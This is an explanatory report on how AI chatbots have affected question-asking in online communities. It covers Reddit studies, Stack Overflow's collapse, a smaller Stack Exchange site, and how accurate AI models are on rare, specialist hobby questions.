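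Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, pretending each time that ChatGPT had just come out. Any effect at those dates must have had another cause. For the informational communities, the average effect was almost zero, which suggests that they and the hobby communities normally move together. But the estimates for individual dates ranged from a 12 percent fall to a 10 percent rise, so the 3.4 percent limit looks a little too exact.

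The same check showed that one apparent effect of ChatGPT was an older trend. Posts in six communities for questions asked out of curiosity, such as one that explains things as if to a five-year-old, fell by 18.3 percent relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT came out. Chance would produce a gap like that only about twice in a thousand tries. But these communities also lost an average of about 18 percent at the 66 pretend launches, because they had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years.

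Most people hadn't yet tried a chatbot by May 2023, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021 and 2022 with 2024 and 2025. This time the informational communities had 24 percent more posts than the hobby communities' trend would predict. The researchers don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google's licensing deal and its overviews arrived in the same period. The timing suggests that the deal or Google's wider promotion of forums was the cause, since the gap reached about 43 percent in early 2024, after the deal and before overviews, and then drifted back towards zero through 2025. VerticalScope's audience rose and fell in much the same way a few months later.

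### The hobby communities were the yardstick

All of Ibrahim and Zaki's findings are relative to hobby communities, so their study can't show whether hobby communities themselves declined. If people had posted 10 percent less about their hobbies after ChatGPT's release, and 5.4 percent less about law and car repairs, the calculation would still give a 5.1 percent rise for the informational communities, because 94.6 is 5.1 percent more than 90.

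The researchers assumed that a chatbot could do little to replace hobby communities, whose posts they describe as mostly "projects, photos, and community talk". This is plausible for Lego or knitting, but people who keep aquariums or reptiles also ask why an animal is ill, and a chatbot will answer that as readily as a question about a gearbox.

Their other results give some indirect evidence that posts in hobby communities did not drop sharply in the first six months after ChatGPT came out. A sharp drop should have made every other group rise relative to the hobby communities, but the curiosity communities kept to their earlier trend. A fourth group, 29 communities where people look for human support over grief, divorce or loneliness, had usually gained about 11 percent a year on the hobby communities but lost 2 percent that year. Hobby posts could still have dropped sharply if posts in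 the other groups fell as well.

The later period is less reassuring. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the informational and curiosity communities both did better relative to the hobby communities than they had in the one earlier comparison of the same length. A decline in hobby posts could explain this, but so could Google sending more people to threads that answer questions. Neither easily explains why the support communities did worse than before.

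The study also leaves out very small communities, because it required a median of at least 100 posts a month. This rule excluded the whittling community, and a related rule excluded the crossword community. The 100-post minimum would also exclude the imaginary forum with 20 questions a month, and probably many real independent forums. Zhang and colleagues required only ten posts in a single month, but they studied overviews, not chatbots.

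A researcher could fill much of this gap with little work, because Ibrahim and Zaki list all 90 hobby communities and the monthly counts are public. The researcher could separate communities where people mostly ask for help, such as those for planted tanks and sick reptiles, from communities where people mostly show what they have made, and check whether the help communities fell behind the others after November 2022.

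### Could chatbots have written the missing posts?

The number of posts could stay steady even if people left, because machine-written posts could replace theirs. To check for this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. Their main detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to measure how predictable the words in a text are, since chatbot text tends to be more predictable than human text.

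AI detectors often flag human writing as AI-generated, especially writing by people using a second language. So the researchers did not label individual posts. They averaged the scores for each community and tested whether the average had risen more in informational communities than in hobby ones. If a detector consistently scores certain writers too high, it does so in both periods, and the error cancels out as long as the same sort of people keep posting.

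To turn scores into shares of posts, they gave four AI models the titles of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and asked each model to write the posts. The machine-written versions scored between 1.56 and 2.48 points higher than the human posts, depending on the model. The average score in the informational communities had risen by 0.053 points relative to the hobby communities. Dividing that rise by 2.48 and by 1.56 gives 2.1 and 3.4 percent, so the share of machine-written posts grew by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities. It would have needed to grow by 5.1 points more to hide a fall of 8.3 percent, the smallest that other researchers had reported for Reddit. The margins of error reach up to 6.5 points for the model hardest to detect, so the test makes a hidden fall unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

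Comments are harder to check for AI writing because they are short. Fast-DetectGPT could reliably recognise only those written by GPT-4o. A second detector, Binoculars, could also recognise those by Claude Sonnet 4, and it found no meaningful difference between informational and hobby communities. Neither detector could reliably recognise comments by the other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, so those would have gone undetected.

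The test is even less informative about hobby communities, because it measures only whether machine-written text spread faster in one group than in the other. If members of the bonsai and aquarium communities had pasted in chatbot answers as often as people giving legal advice, the test would have shown no difference. The detector also couldn't score many hobby posts, such as a photograph of a new tank with a one-line caption, because it needs at least 200 characters. In 2021–22, only about a fifth of the sampled hobby posts were that long.

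### Why did other researchers find a decline?

In *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, Gao and Hahn (2025) studied places where people ask about relationships, careers and health. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, they found that 17 Reddit communities lost 0.227 posts a day for every 10,000 members after ChatGPT came out, or 8.3 percent of the average of 2.742. The National University of Singapore describes an earlier version with 20 communities, in which both posts and comments fell significantly. In health communities, posts fell less than elsewhere and comments fell more.

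Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, even though questions on the same topics fell sharply at Stack Overflow. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, studied a community for American students preparing for the SAT, a college admissions test. Requests to explain a test question didn't drop when ChatGPT arrived, except for a dip of about 14 percent in mathematics that later began to reverse. Requests for study advice had been flat or falling slightly, then started to grow. This is roughly the difference one would expect between questions with one right answer and questions about what to do, but the study had no comparison group.

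Ibrahim and Zaki think that most of the disagreement comes from drift, meaning that different kinds of Reddit community grow and shrink at different rates regardless of AI. By their measurements, support communities and curiosity communities moved about 30 percent apart in one year with no event to cause it. If a type of community was already declining, comparing it with its own past will show a fall after any date. Neither Gao and Hahn nor Burtch and colleagues had a comparison group from the same months. Both compared communities with themselves a year earlier.

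This is a good warning, but it applies only to drift that speeds up or slows down. Burtch and colleagues measured the change around November 30, 2022, and subtracted the change around the same date in 2021. If a community loses a steady 1 percent of its posts every month, it loses the same proportion in both winters and the drift cancels. The 66 pretend launches suggest that drift often changes speed, since posting in the same informational communities fell relative to hobby communities in some years and rose in others.

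Ibrahim and Zaki have shown that drift could produce an 8.3 percent fall, but not that it did, because they used their own list of communities and didn't repeat the calculation on the 17 that Gao and Hahn studied. The support communities in their study, which include relationship advice, did about 11 percent worse as a group against hobbies than their usual trend. Swings of that size also appeared at the pretend launches, so the result may mean nothing, and the researchers decline to interpret it. But people might well have taken some of their private troubles to a chatbot while continuing to ask Reddit about their cars.

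Gao and Hahn's counting method may also have affected their result. Many people who join a Reddit community never leave, so membership tends to grow. If a community with 100,000 members gets 27 posts a day, and membership then rises by 9 percent while the posts stay at 27, the number of posts per member falls by about 8 percent without anybody posting less. This could have affected their result only if they updated the membership figures over the period.

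Burtch and colleagues offer a different explanation, social fabric, for the lack of a decline in the developer communities. People go to Stack Overflow for an answer, but in Reddit's developer communities they also chat, complain and get to know each other, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that. The researchers inferred this from the contrast between the two sites, without measuring friendships or testing the idea directly. The sites differ in many other ways, including how strictly they police questions, and the data end in March 2023.

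If they are right, it is encouraging for hobby forums, where regulars may have known each other for a decade and recognise one another's tanks. But those ties can only keep people on a forum if they already have them. Krystal had none when her fish began to die, and a beginner like her today could ask a chatbot first and never find out that the forum offers more than answers.

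## What does the collapse of Stack Overflow show about hobby forums?

Programmers have answered each other's technical questions on Stack Overflow since 2008. People posted 109,120 new questions there in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, but only 969 in September 2026. AI chatbots and coding assistants explain most of that fall, though the site was already shrinking and many newcomers found it unfriendly. Hobby forums share some of its weaknesses, but programming suits AI answers unusually well, so the average hobby forum is unlikely to shrink as fast.

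### From 207,204 questions a month to 969

Anyone can check these figures. Stack Overflow belongs to a network of question-and-answer sites called Stack Exchange, which lets the public search its database with a tool called the Data Explorer. PPC Land published these totals in August 2026:

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (busiest year) | 2,183,926 | 181,994 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 154,605 |
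| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,356 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 65,709 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,221 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,082 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,760 |

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, repeated the count in late October and found 1,019 questions for August, 969 for September and 808 for the first 24 days of October, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month. The fall may be levelling off near a thousand a month, but three months are too few to be sure.

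Question totals for recent months are less certain than they look. July's total fell from 1,442 when counted in August to 1,175 when counted in October, while June's rose from 1,076 to 1,705. Deleted questions disappear from the database, which would explain the fall in July's total but not the rise in June's. Deletions also make the long decline look slightly gentler than it was, because people have had more years to delete old questions than new ones.

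The monthly count took almost nine years to halve, from March 2014 to November 2022. Since then it has halved about every seven months.

### The site was shrinking before ChatGPT

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the start of the decline to 2014, when Stack Overflow made its moderators more efficient. They closed more questions, did so faster, and removed more of those they judged to be poor. Its writer stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent ran into trouble, such as a closed question, no reply or an unexplained negative score. Stack Overflow admitted in April 2018 that it "isn't very welcoming" (quoted in the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*).

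The site's rules probably also limited new questions. Moderators close a question if somebody has already asked it, and the archive now holds roughly 24 million questions, so a beginner's question is very likely to be a duplicate. Hobby forums tend to be more tolerant of repeated questions. Fishkeepers will explain ammonia again to each new beginner, who may then stay.

Annual totals stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017 and then slipped. They recovered briefly in 2020, during the pandemic, when programmers working from home could no longer ask the colleague at the next desk. In the summer of 2023, volunteer moderators went on strike over the company's policy on AI-written posts. Poleg cites the strike and the policy changes that followed in *Questions Humans Still Ask* as reasons not to blame AI alone for the decline after 2022.

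Stack Overflow's older problems can account for only a small part of the fall in questions after 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15 percent a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, people would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025. They asked 108,981, or 87 percent fewer. This comparison overstates the effect of the older problems, because starting from the pandemic peak makes the earlier decline look steeper than it was.

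The two causes also reinforce each other. People put up with an unfriendly site while it was the best place to get an answer, but ChatGPT then offered a polite reply to any question, including a duplicate. Turning away duplicate questions drove some newcomers from Stack Overflow before ChatGPT, and it may have driven away far more afterwards. A hobby forum that tells beginners to use the search function has the same problem.

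### The early estimates of ChatGPT's effect

Three research teams tried to measure how much of the fall ChatGPT caused in its first few months. They used different comparisons:

| Study | Compared with | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less | 25% within six months |
| Xue and colleagues | Other activity within Stack Overflow | 14% on average, 28% by May 2023 |
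| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow itself a year earlier | A clear fall, largest on topics ChatGPT handles well |

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used difference-in-differences. Their comparison sites included Russian and Chinese counterparts of Stack Overflow, in countries where access to ChatGPT is restricted, and forums for mathematics, which the first ChatGPT did badly. An earlier version of their paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), put the average fall in weekly posts at 15.6 percent and the fall by the end of April 2023 at about 25 percent. The headline figure is therefore the effect at the end of the period, not the average over it.

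Events specific to Stack Overflow could have inflated these figures. The site banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT came out, and deleting them would lower the number of posts even if just as many people were visiting.

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue et al., 2026) counted only questions and found a similar result, an average fall of 14.09 percent that grew to 27.88 percent by May 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that a conference version of the same study reported a fall of just 2.6 percent, so the choice of method mattered a great deal.

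Burtch and colleagues found that visits to Stack Overflow and questions posted there both fell. Ibrahim and Zaki's warning about drift applies to all three estimates, but drift couldn't have caused what happened next.

These estimates are best read as measurements of an effect that had barely begun. A single 28 percent cut from ChatGPT would have taken Stack Overflow from 109,120 questions a month to about 79,000. It reached that level within months and kept falling to about a thousand. Researchers therefore can't infer much about a hobby forum's fourth year from a small effect in the first six months.

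### Chatbots did this, not search summaries

The annual total fell by 41 percent in 2023, before Google showed AI Overviews to the general public. All three early estimates also cover only periods before then. Overviews therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have added to the later losses.

Programmers' growing use of AI fits the timing better. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent of the developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. New questions fell by 41, 49 and 73 percent in those years. The steepest fall came in 2025, as programmers took up coding agents, AI programs that read a project's files, change the code and run it. In the company's 2026 survey, 66 percent of the AI users worked with coding agents and 63 percent with chatbots. A programmer who uses an agent may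 never see a search page.

However, 83 percent of developers still search online for answers and 70 percent ask an AI, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). About 64 percent visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16 percent visit it more, to check where an AI answer came from. The second group's behavior resembles the discovery effect, but that group is a quarter the size of the first and has shrunk since last year. People who answer a Stack Overflow survey are also probably fonder of the site than programmers in general.

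Stack Overflow says that reports of its death are exaggerated. Its senior vice president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people confuse a change in how developers reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. The archive is still there, and the company licenses it to AI developers, sells a knowledge tool to businesses and has opened an exchange where AI agents share solutions. This is a reasonable defence of the company, but it doesn't help an orchid forum, which has no business customers. If the forum's members stopped asking questions, the owner would be left paying to host an archive.

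### Easy questions disappeared first

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined what kinds of questions programmers stopped asking. They took 30 questions a day at random from a five-year period, 54,600 in all, and had an AI model label each one as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7 percent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 percent to about 54 percent.

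As a check that didn't depend on the model's judgement, the researchers measured the complexity of the code people pasted into their questions by counting the separate paths through it. Complexity had been steady in the year before ChatGPT and then began to rise.

It would be easy to conclude that Stack Overflow has lost its trivial questions and kept the valuable ones. But these are shares of a total that was collapsing. Applying them to the monthly counts gives a rough idea of the actual numbers:

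| | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 109,120 | 4,166 | −96% |
| Basic | about 36,600 | about 280 | −99% |
| Advanced | about 16,400 | about 2,240 | −86% |

The labelled questions were about Python, so the calculation assumes that the rest of the site changed in the same way, though Han and colleagues found a change in the same direction across 30 programming languages. The site also lost about six in seven of its hard questions, which look plentiful only because almost all the easy ones disappeared.

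The researchers also asked whether questions fell most on topics where AI had the most material to learn from. They called a topic data-rich if Stack Overflow already had many questions about it before ChatGPT, such as loops, and data-scarce if it had few, such as some specialised testing tools. The share of questions shifted from data-rich topics to data-scarce ones. This suggests that hobby forums would lose common questions, such as those about goldfish, before rare and specific ones on which little has been written, such as why a particular African killifish won't spawn.

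Han and colleagues' numbers don't clearly support their claim that the loss of easy questions is concentrated almost entirely in data-rich topics. After ChatGPT, the weekly share of basic questions fell faster by 0.13 percentage points in data-rich topics and by 0.11 points in data-scarce ones. The data-scarce figure isn't statistically significant, but its margin of error is bound to be wide because the rarest fifth of topic labels accounts for only about 0.2 percent of all labels used. Beginners may have stopped asking easy questions about obscure subjects almost as quickly as about popular ones.

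This affects how searchers become regulars. Krystal came to the forum with a question about dying fish, a basic one in a data-rich subject. Experts may find a forum that receives only hard questions more interesting, and may prefer it for a while, but it would have fewer beginners who might become experts.

### The people who used to answer

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed 926,739 people who had posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT. They called someone a consumer if at least 80 percent of their posts were questions, and a producer if at least 80 percent were answers. About 95 percent of users had posted fewer than ten times and belonged to neither group.

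In the year after ChatGPT's release, consumers asked fewer questions but posted more answers. Their answers became more similar to those that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, gave to the same questions, and askers accepted them less often. Producers asked as many questions as before but answered fewer, and askers became more likely to accept their answers.

The same could easily happen on a hobby forum, with keen beginners pasting in chatbot replies while experienced keepers post less. The fish keeper who complained on MonsterFishKeepers about members pasting in such replies was describing the same behaviour as that of the consumers in Kim and colleagues' data. However, the study has no comparison group and ends in November 2023. It also can't show why the producers answered less. They may have grown tired of the site or had fewer questions to answer.

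### A small site with a large drop

Stack Overflow is thousands of times bigger than a typical hobby forum, so Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site on the same network, is a better comparison in size. People there ask about writing programs for Ethereum, a blockchain best known for its cryptocurrency. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) analysed all 54,637 questions from 2016 to 2025.

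| Year | Questions | Median wait for a first answer | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10,392 | 1.36 hours | 14% |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 2.64 hours | 21% |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 3.35 hours | 18% |
| 2023 | 4,988 | 5.08 hours | 19% |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 8.43 hours | 20% |
| 2025 | 873 | 12.83 hours | 31% |

By 2025 the site received a question roughly every ten hours, which would be ordinary for a small hobby forum. Half of those who got an answer waited at least 13 hours, and almost a third of questions got none. Someone fixing a program can usually wait until the next day, but a fishkeeper whose fish are gasping at the surface can't, and will ask a chatbot instead. Slow answers then drive more people away, which gives experts less reason to visit.

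The row for 2020 shows that low activity alone doesn't make a site slow to answer. Activity fell by 64 percent between 2018 and 2020, when cryptocurrency prices slumped, yet people still got answers within three hours. The site recovered with the market, which makes its later fall harder to interpret, because cryptocurrencies slumped again in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT arrived. Abdelaziz concludes that the data can't separate the two causes. But by 2025 the site had fallen far below the bottom of the earlier slump, so the market seems unlikely to explain the whole decline.

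The experts had started to leave well before ChatGPT. Stack Exchange users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. Users with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5 percent of the accepted answers in 2020, 10.9 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2024. That share rose to 23.6 percent in 2025, but only 212 answers were accepted that year. The share of answered questions with an accepted answer also fell from about 60 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2022, and then more slowly to 35 percent.

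A site can lose its most experienced members while its question count still looks healthy. Ethereum Stack Exchange had more than twice as many questions in 2022 as in 2020, but far fewer of its accepted answers came from its most trusted members. A hobby forum owner who watches only the number of posts would miss this, but could also count how many of this month's answers came from people who were answering five years ago.

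### How much is a hobby like programming?

Several features of programming help AI replace a forum. A programmer can test an answer by running the code, often within seconds. Kim and colleagues cite the ease of verifying programming answers, compared with advice or opinions, as a reason to study Stack Overflow. AI can draw on official documentation for most languages and tools, and on some 36 million human answers in Stack Overflow's archive. AI assistants also work inside the programmer's own tools, where they can read the code and error messages directly.

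Few hobby questions have all of these advantages. The table gives rough judgements for five of them:

| Question | How soon can you test the answer? | Written authority | What can the AI see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this program crash? | Seconds | Official documentation | The code and the error message |
| Why has my lizard stopped eating? | Days or weeks | Veterinary books, with gaps for rare species | Whatever the keeper types or photographs |
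| Why is my dovetail joint loose? | Minutes, at the cost of some wood | Many books and videos | The finished joint, but not how you held the saw |
| Which mushroom is this? | Possibly too late | Field guides | A photograph, without the smell or the buried base |
| How strong is my home-brewed beer? | Seconds | A standard formula | The two readings it needs |

A lizard may refuse food because its enclosure is too cold for it to digest a meal, it is about to shed its skin, it is ill, or it is winter. The keeper can raise the temperature today but may need a week to see whether that helped, and a lizard that recovers might have done so anyway. A good forum reply starts by asking for the temperature at the warm end of the enclosure and how the keeper measured it, which a chatbot can also ask, though it can't check the reading itself.

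The joint is quick to test. The advice to saw on the waste side of the line, so that the blade removes wood meant to be discarded, is easy to state but harder to follow. A photograph shows a gap but may not show whether the saw tilted or the chisel bruised the edge, so the skill is partly tacit. An AI answer may be as good as any other written answer to this question.

Identifying a fungus is the most dangerous of these. The death cap grows from a cup-like sac that soil often hides, so a photo taken from above can miss the feature that would warn an expert. Someone who eats one usually feels well for at least six hours, and by then the poison has begun to damage the liver. Nobody can safely test an answer by eating the mushroom, so checking it takes a microscope or an expert.

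The beer question, by contrast, is almost exactly like a coding question. A brewer measures the density of the liquid before and after fermentation, subtracts the second reading from the first and multiplies by 131.25. If the readings are 1.050 and 1.010, the beer is about 5.25 percent alcohol. Similar hobby questions include which gear ratio suits a hill, how many litres an aquarium holds, and whether a certain bearing fits a certain bicycle frame. Questions from hobbies that involve programming, such as 3D printing and home automation, are even closer to coding questions. Forums are most likely to lose questions like these, and may have lost some already.

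People may still stop asking on forums even when AI answers are hard to test. A programmer whose AI answer fails knows it at once and can take the remaining problem to Stack Overflow. A beginner with a sick lizard may believe a wrong answer and never learn that forum members would have answered differently. The features that make AI advice riskier in a hobby therefore do more to keep forums useful than to keep people visiting them. People choose where to ask based on what seems convenient and trustworthy at the time.

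### Stack Exchange already has hobby sites

Stack Exchange's sites about gardening, woodworking, pets, home brewing and bicycles would test the analogy much better, because they use the same software and much the same rules as Stack Overflow. A search of recent research papers found no question counts for any of them, though someone may have published some elsewhere.

The closest evidence concerns bans on AI-written posts across the network. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found that after a ban, people in communities outside science and technology seemed to expect more personal experience and put more of it into their posts, while the content of science and technology communities hardly changed. This fits the idea that people value a human reply more when the question isn't purely factual, but it doesn't show whether they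 ask as often as they used to.

Someone could fill this gap in an afternoon. The query behind the Stack Overflow figures counts the questions posted each month, and it should work for the other sites with few changes. The counts would also test the analogy. If AI mainly replaces questions whose answers people can look up and test, the bicycle and home-brewing sites should have lost a larger share of their questions since November 2022 than the pets site. If all five fell about equally, convenience probably matters more than the kind of question.

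The timing of a decline would help to separate the effect of chatbots from that of search summaries, since a fall that began in early 2023 can't be due to AI Overviews. Yearly totals would be safer than monthly ones because small counts vary so much by chance. Researchers should also go back to at least 2016, because some of these sites, like Stack Overflow, may have been shrinking long before people could ask chatbots their questions.

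## How accurate are AI answers to specialist hobby questions?

In early 2026, Google's AI Overviews correctly answered about 91 percent of a set of difficult factual questions. Each of those questions had one right answer, whereas hobbyists often want advice that depends on their circumstances. AI models also struggle most with long-tail questions, which are specific, rarely asked and little written about, and forum archives are full of them. A beginner with a sick lizard mostly has to trust an AI answer, unlike a programmer, who can test one in seconds.

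### Why models miss rare facts

A model learns a fact better when its training data repeats it more often. If thousands of pages mention that goldfish produce a lot of waste, their small effects on the model add up, and it can reproduce the fact. A breeding tip for a rare killifish that appears in only one forum thread from 2009 may have almost no effect on the model.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. If the question is where the poet Dante was born, for example, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there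 were around 10,000. The counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. Both versions did badly on the rare questions, which left little room for the second to do worse.

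Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found the same pattern with 14,000 questions, measuring each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, three models of increasing size got 15, 16 and 19 percent right. The largest was a version of GPT-3, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT. Making a model bigger mostly helped it with popular subjects.

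Researchers also found that models could answer some questions about obscure subjects by guessing from the name. A model could probably guess that the Congo tetra comes from the Congo without having learned anything about the fish. The same kind of guess would be wrong for guinea pigs, which come from South America.

These were models from 2022, and newer ones know far more. The best scores on a test of specialist facts, described below, rose from 39 percent in November 2025 to 68 percent in autumn 2026, although the testers removed the easiest questions in between. But hobbyists rarely need only a fact. Working out why a rare fish has stopped eating, for example, takes both facts and commonsense reasoning. *CoLoTa*, a 2025 dataset, tests commonsense reasoning about obscure subjects, because earlier studies had looked only at whether models remember facts about them.

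Models also learn wrong information through repetition. In the MonsterFishKeepers thread about AI Overviews, one member argues that the method most people use will be the most documented, so AI will recommend it whether or not it is the best. Folklore husbandry, meaning care practices adopted without proper testing, spreads among keepers in much the same way.

### How often do models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their knowledge of specialist facts with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test's 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative publications, and they are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of a type of coal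 coke, to one decimal place. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

Another AI model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis uses these marks to calculate what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, gives 5 partial answers and declines the other 15. Its rate is 20 divided by the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50 percent, although only 20 percent of all its responses were wrong. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. A lucky guess counts as correct, so it lowers the number of failures.

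In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported much lower rates for Google's newest models. Combining these rates with the models' accuracy shows how many wrong answers a user would get:

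| Model | Correct answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50% | about 17 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its overall score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than most of its rivals. If it got two-thirds of the questions right, it would give about 20 wrong answers per 100.

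Claude Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but when it attempts an answer, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in 24 for Argon. Someone dosing a sick fish would probably prefer Argon. Argon could also be better for forums, because a beginner has a reason to ask people there if the chatbot's reply is "I don't know", but not if it is a confident guess.

Progress hasn't been steady. In a September comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then revised the test, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points worse than GPT-6 Astra on the revised version. Artificial Analysis warns in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that most models score lower overall on the new version because it has fewer easy questions, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

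The term "hallucination rate" also has more than one meaning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent a few hours later. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis can't have been measuring the same thing. For instance, a model could easily have a rate of 2 percent across all statements in ordinary conversation and 50 percent on hard questions it can't answer.

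The test has no hobby category, and its conditions differ from ordinary use. A person asking about a lizard doesn't tell the chatbot to answer only if it is sure, so the chatbot may guess more often. It may also search the web, which should help. But ChatGPT still cites sources for only a small share of prompts, so most of its answers probably come from the model's memory.

### Does searching the web solve the problem?

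Retrieval helps most with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues gave models one relevant Wikipedia paragraph with each question. With this help, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-3, which answered from memory, on the 4,000 least popular questions. The same help raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points across all the questions.

On popular subjects, however, the extra paragraph sometimes led large models to answer incorrectly when they could have answered correctly without it. Mallen and colleagues got better results by retrieving a paragraph only when the subject was obscure. With this approach, a model would answer a fishkeeper's question about goldfish from memory but search for pages about the killifish.

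Looking up the answer only works if someone has written a page about the killifish and the search engine finds it. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval systems also did somewhat worse on facts that appear in few documents. Search engines usually can't reach breeders' conversations on Discord or Facebook.

### Where the 91 percent comes from

News stories often repeat the claim that AI Overviews are about 91 percent accurate. The figure comes from a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran at the request of the New York Times. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including ones like the hallucination detector it used in the test, so it benefits from concern about AI accuracy. However, its account of the method is fairly detailed.

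The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of a little over 4,000 challenging factual questions that OpenAI created to test models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google and saved the overview and its linked passages. GPT-5 graded whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's detector then checked every sentence against the linked passages. Staff checked small samples of the results from GPT-5 and the detector by hand, including 25 accurate overviews that the detector had checked.

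Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model was behind the overviews, and again in February 2026, with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But correct answers became harder to check, because the share not fully supported by their linked sources rose from 37 to 56 percent. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 percent to about 40 percent. Oumi's own figure for Gemini 3 is 39 percent.

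An unsupported sentence may still be true. An overview might give the right temperature for guppies but link to a page that only discusses feeding them. Oumi also couldn't see all the text given to Google's model and assumed it was only the highlighted passages, page titles and addresses, so some of the missing support may have been elsewhere on the same pages.

The 91 percent figure covers only the answer to the question. If an overview correctly named the year a species was first described but added a wrong adult size, Oumi would still count it as correct. The detector might flag the size as unsupported, but nobody checked whether such extra claims were true. Answers to hobby questions consist largely of extra claims, such as doses, temperatures and warnings.

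A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Google prefers a smaller version with corrected answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. This addresses the objection about wrong answers but not the one about what people search for.

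beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the New York Times as calculating that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9 percent error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. But this assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If overviews appeared on 43 percent of searches, the total would be about 22 million an hour, and lower still if everyday questions are easier.

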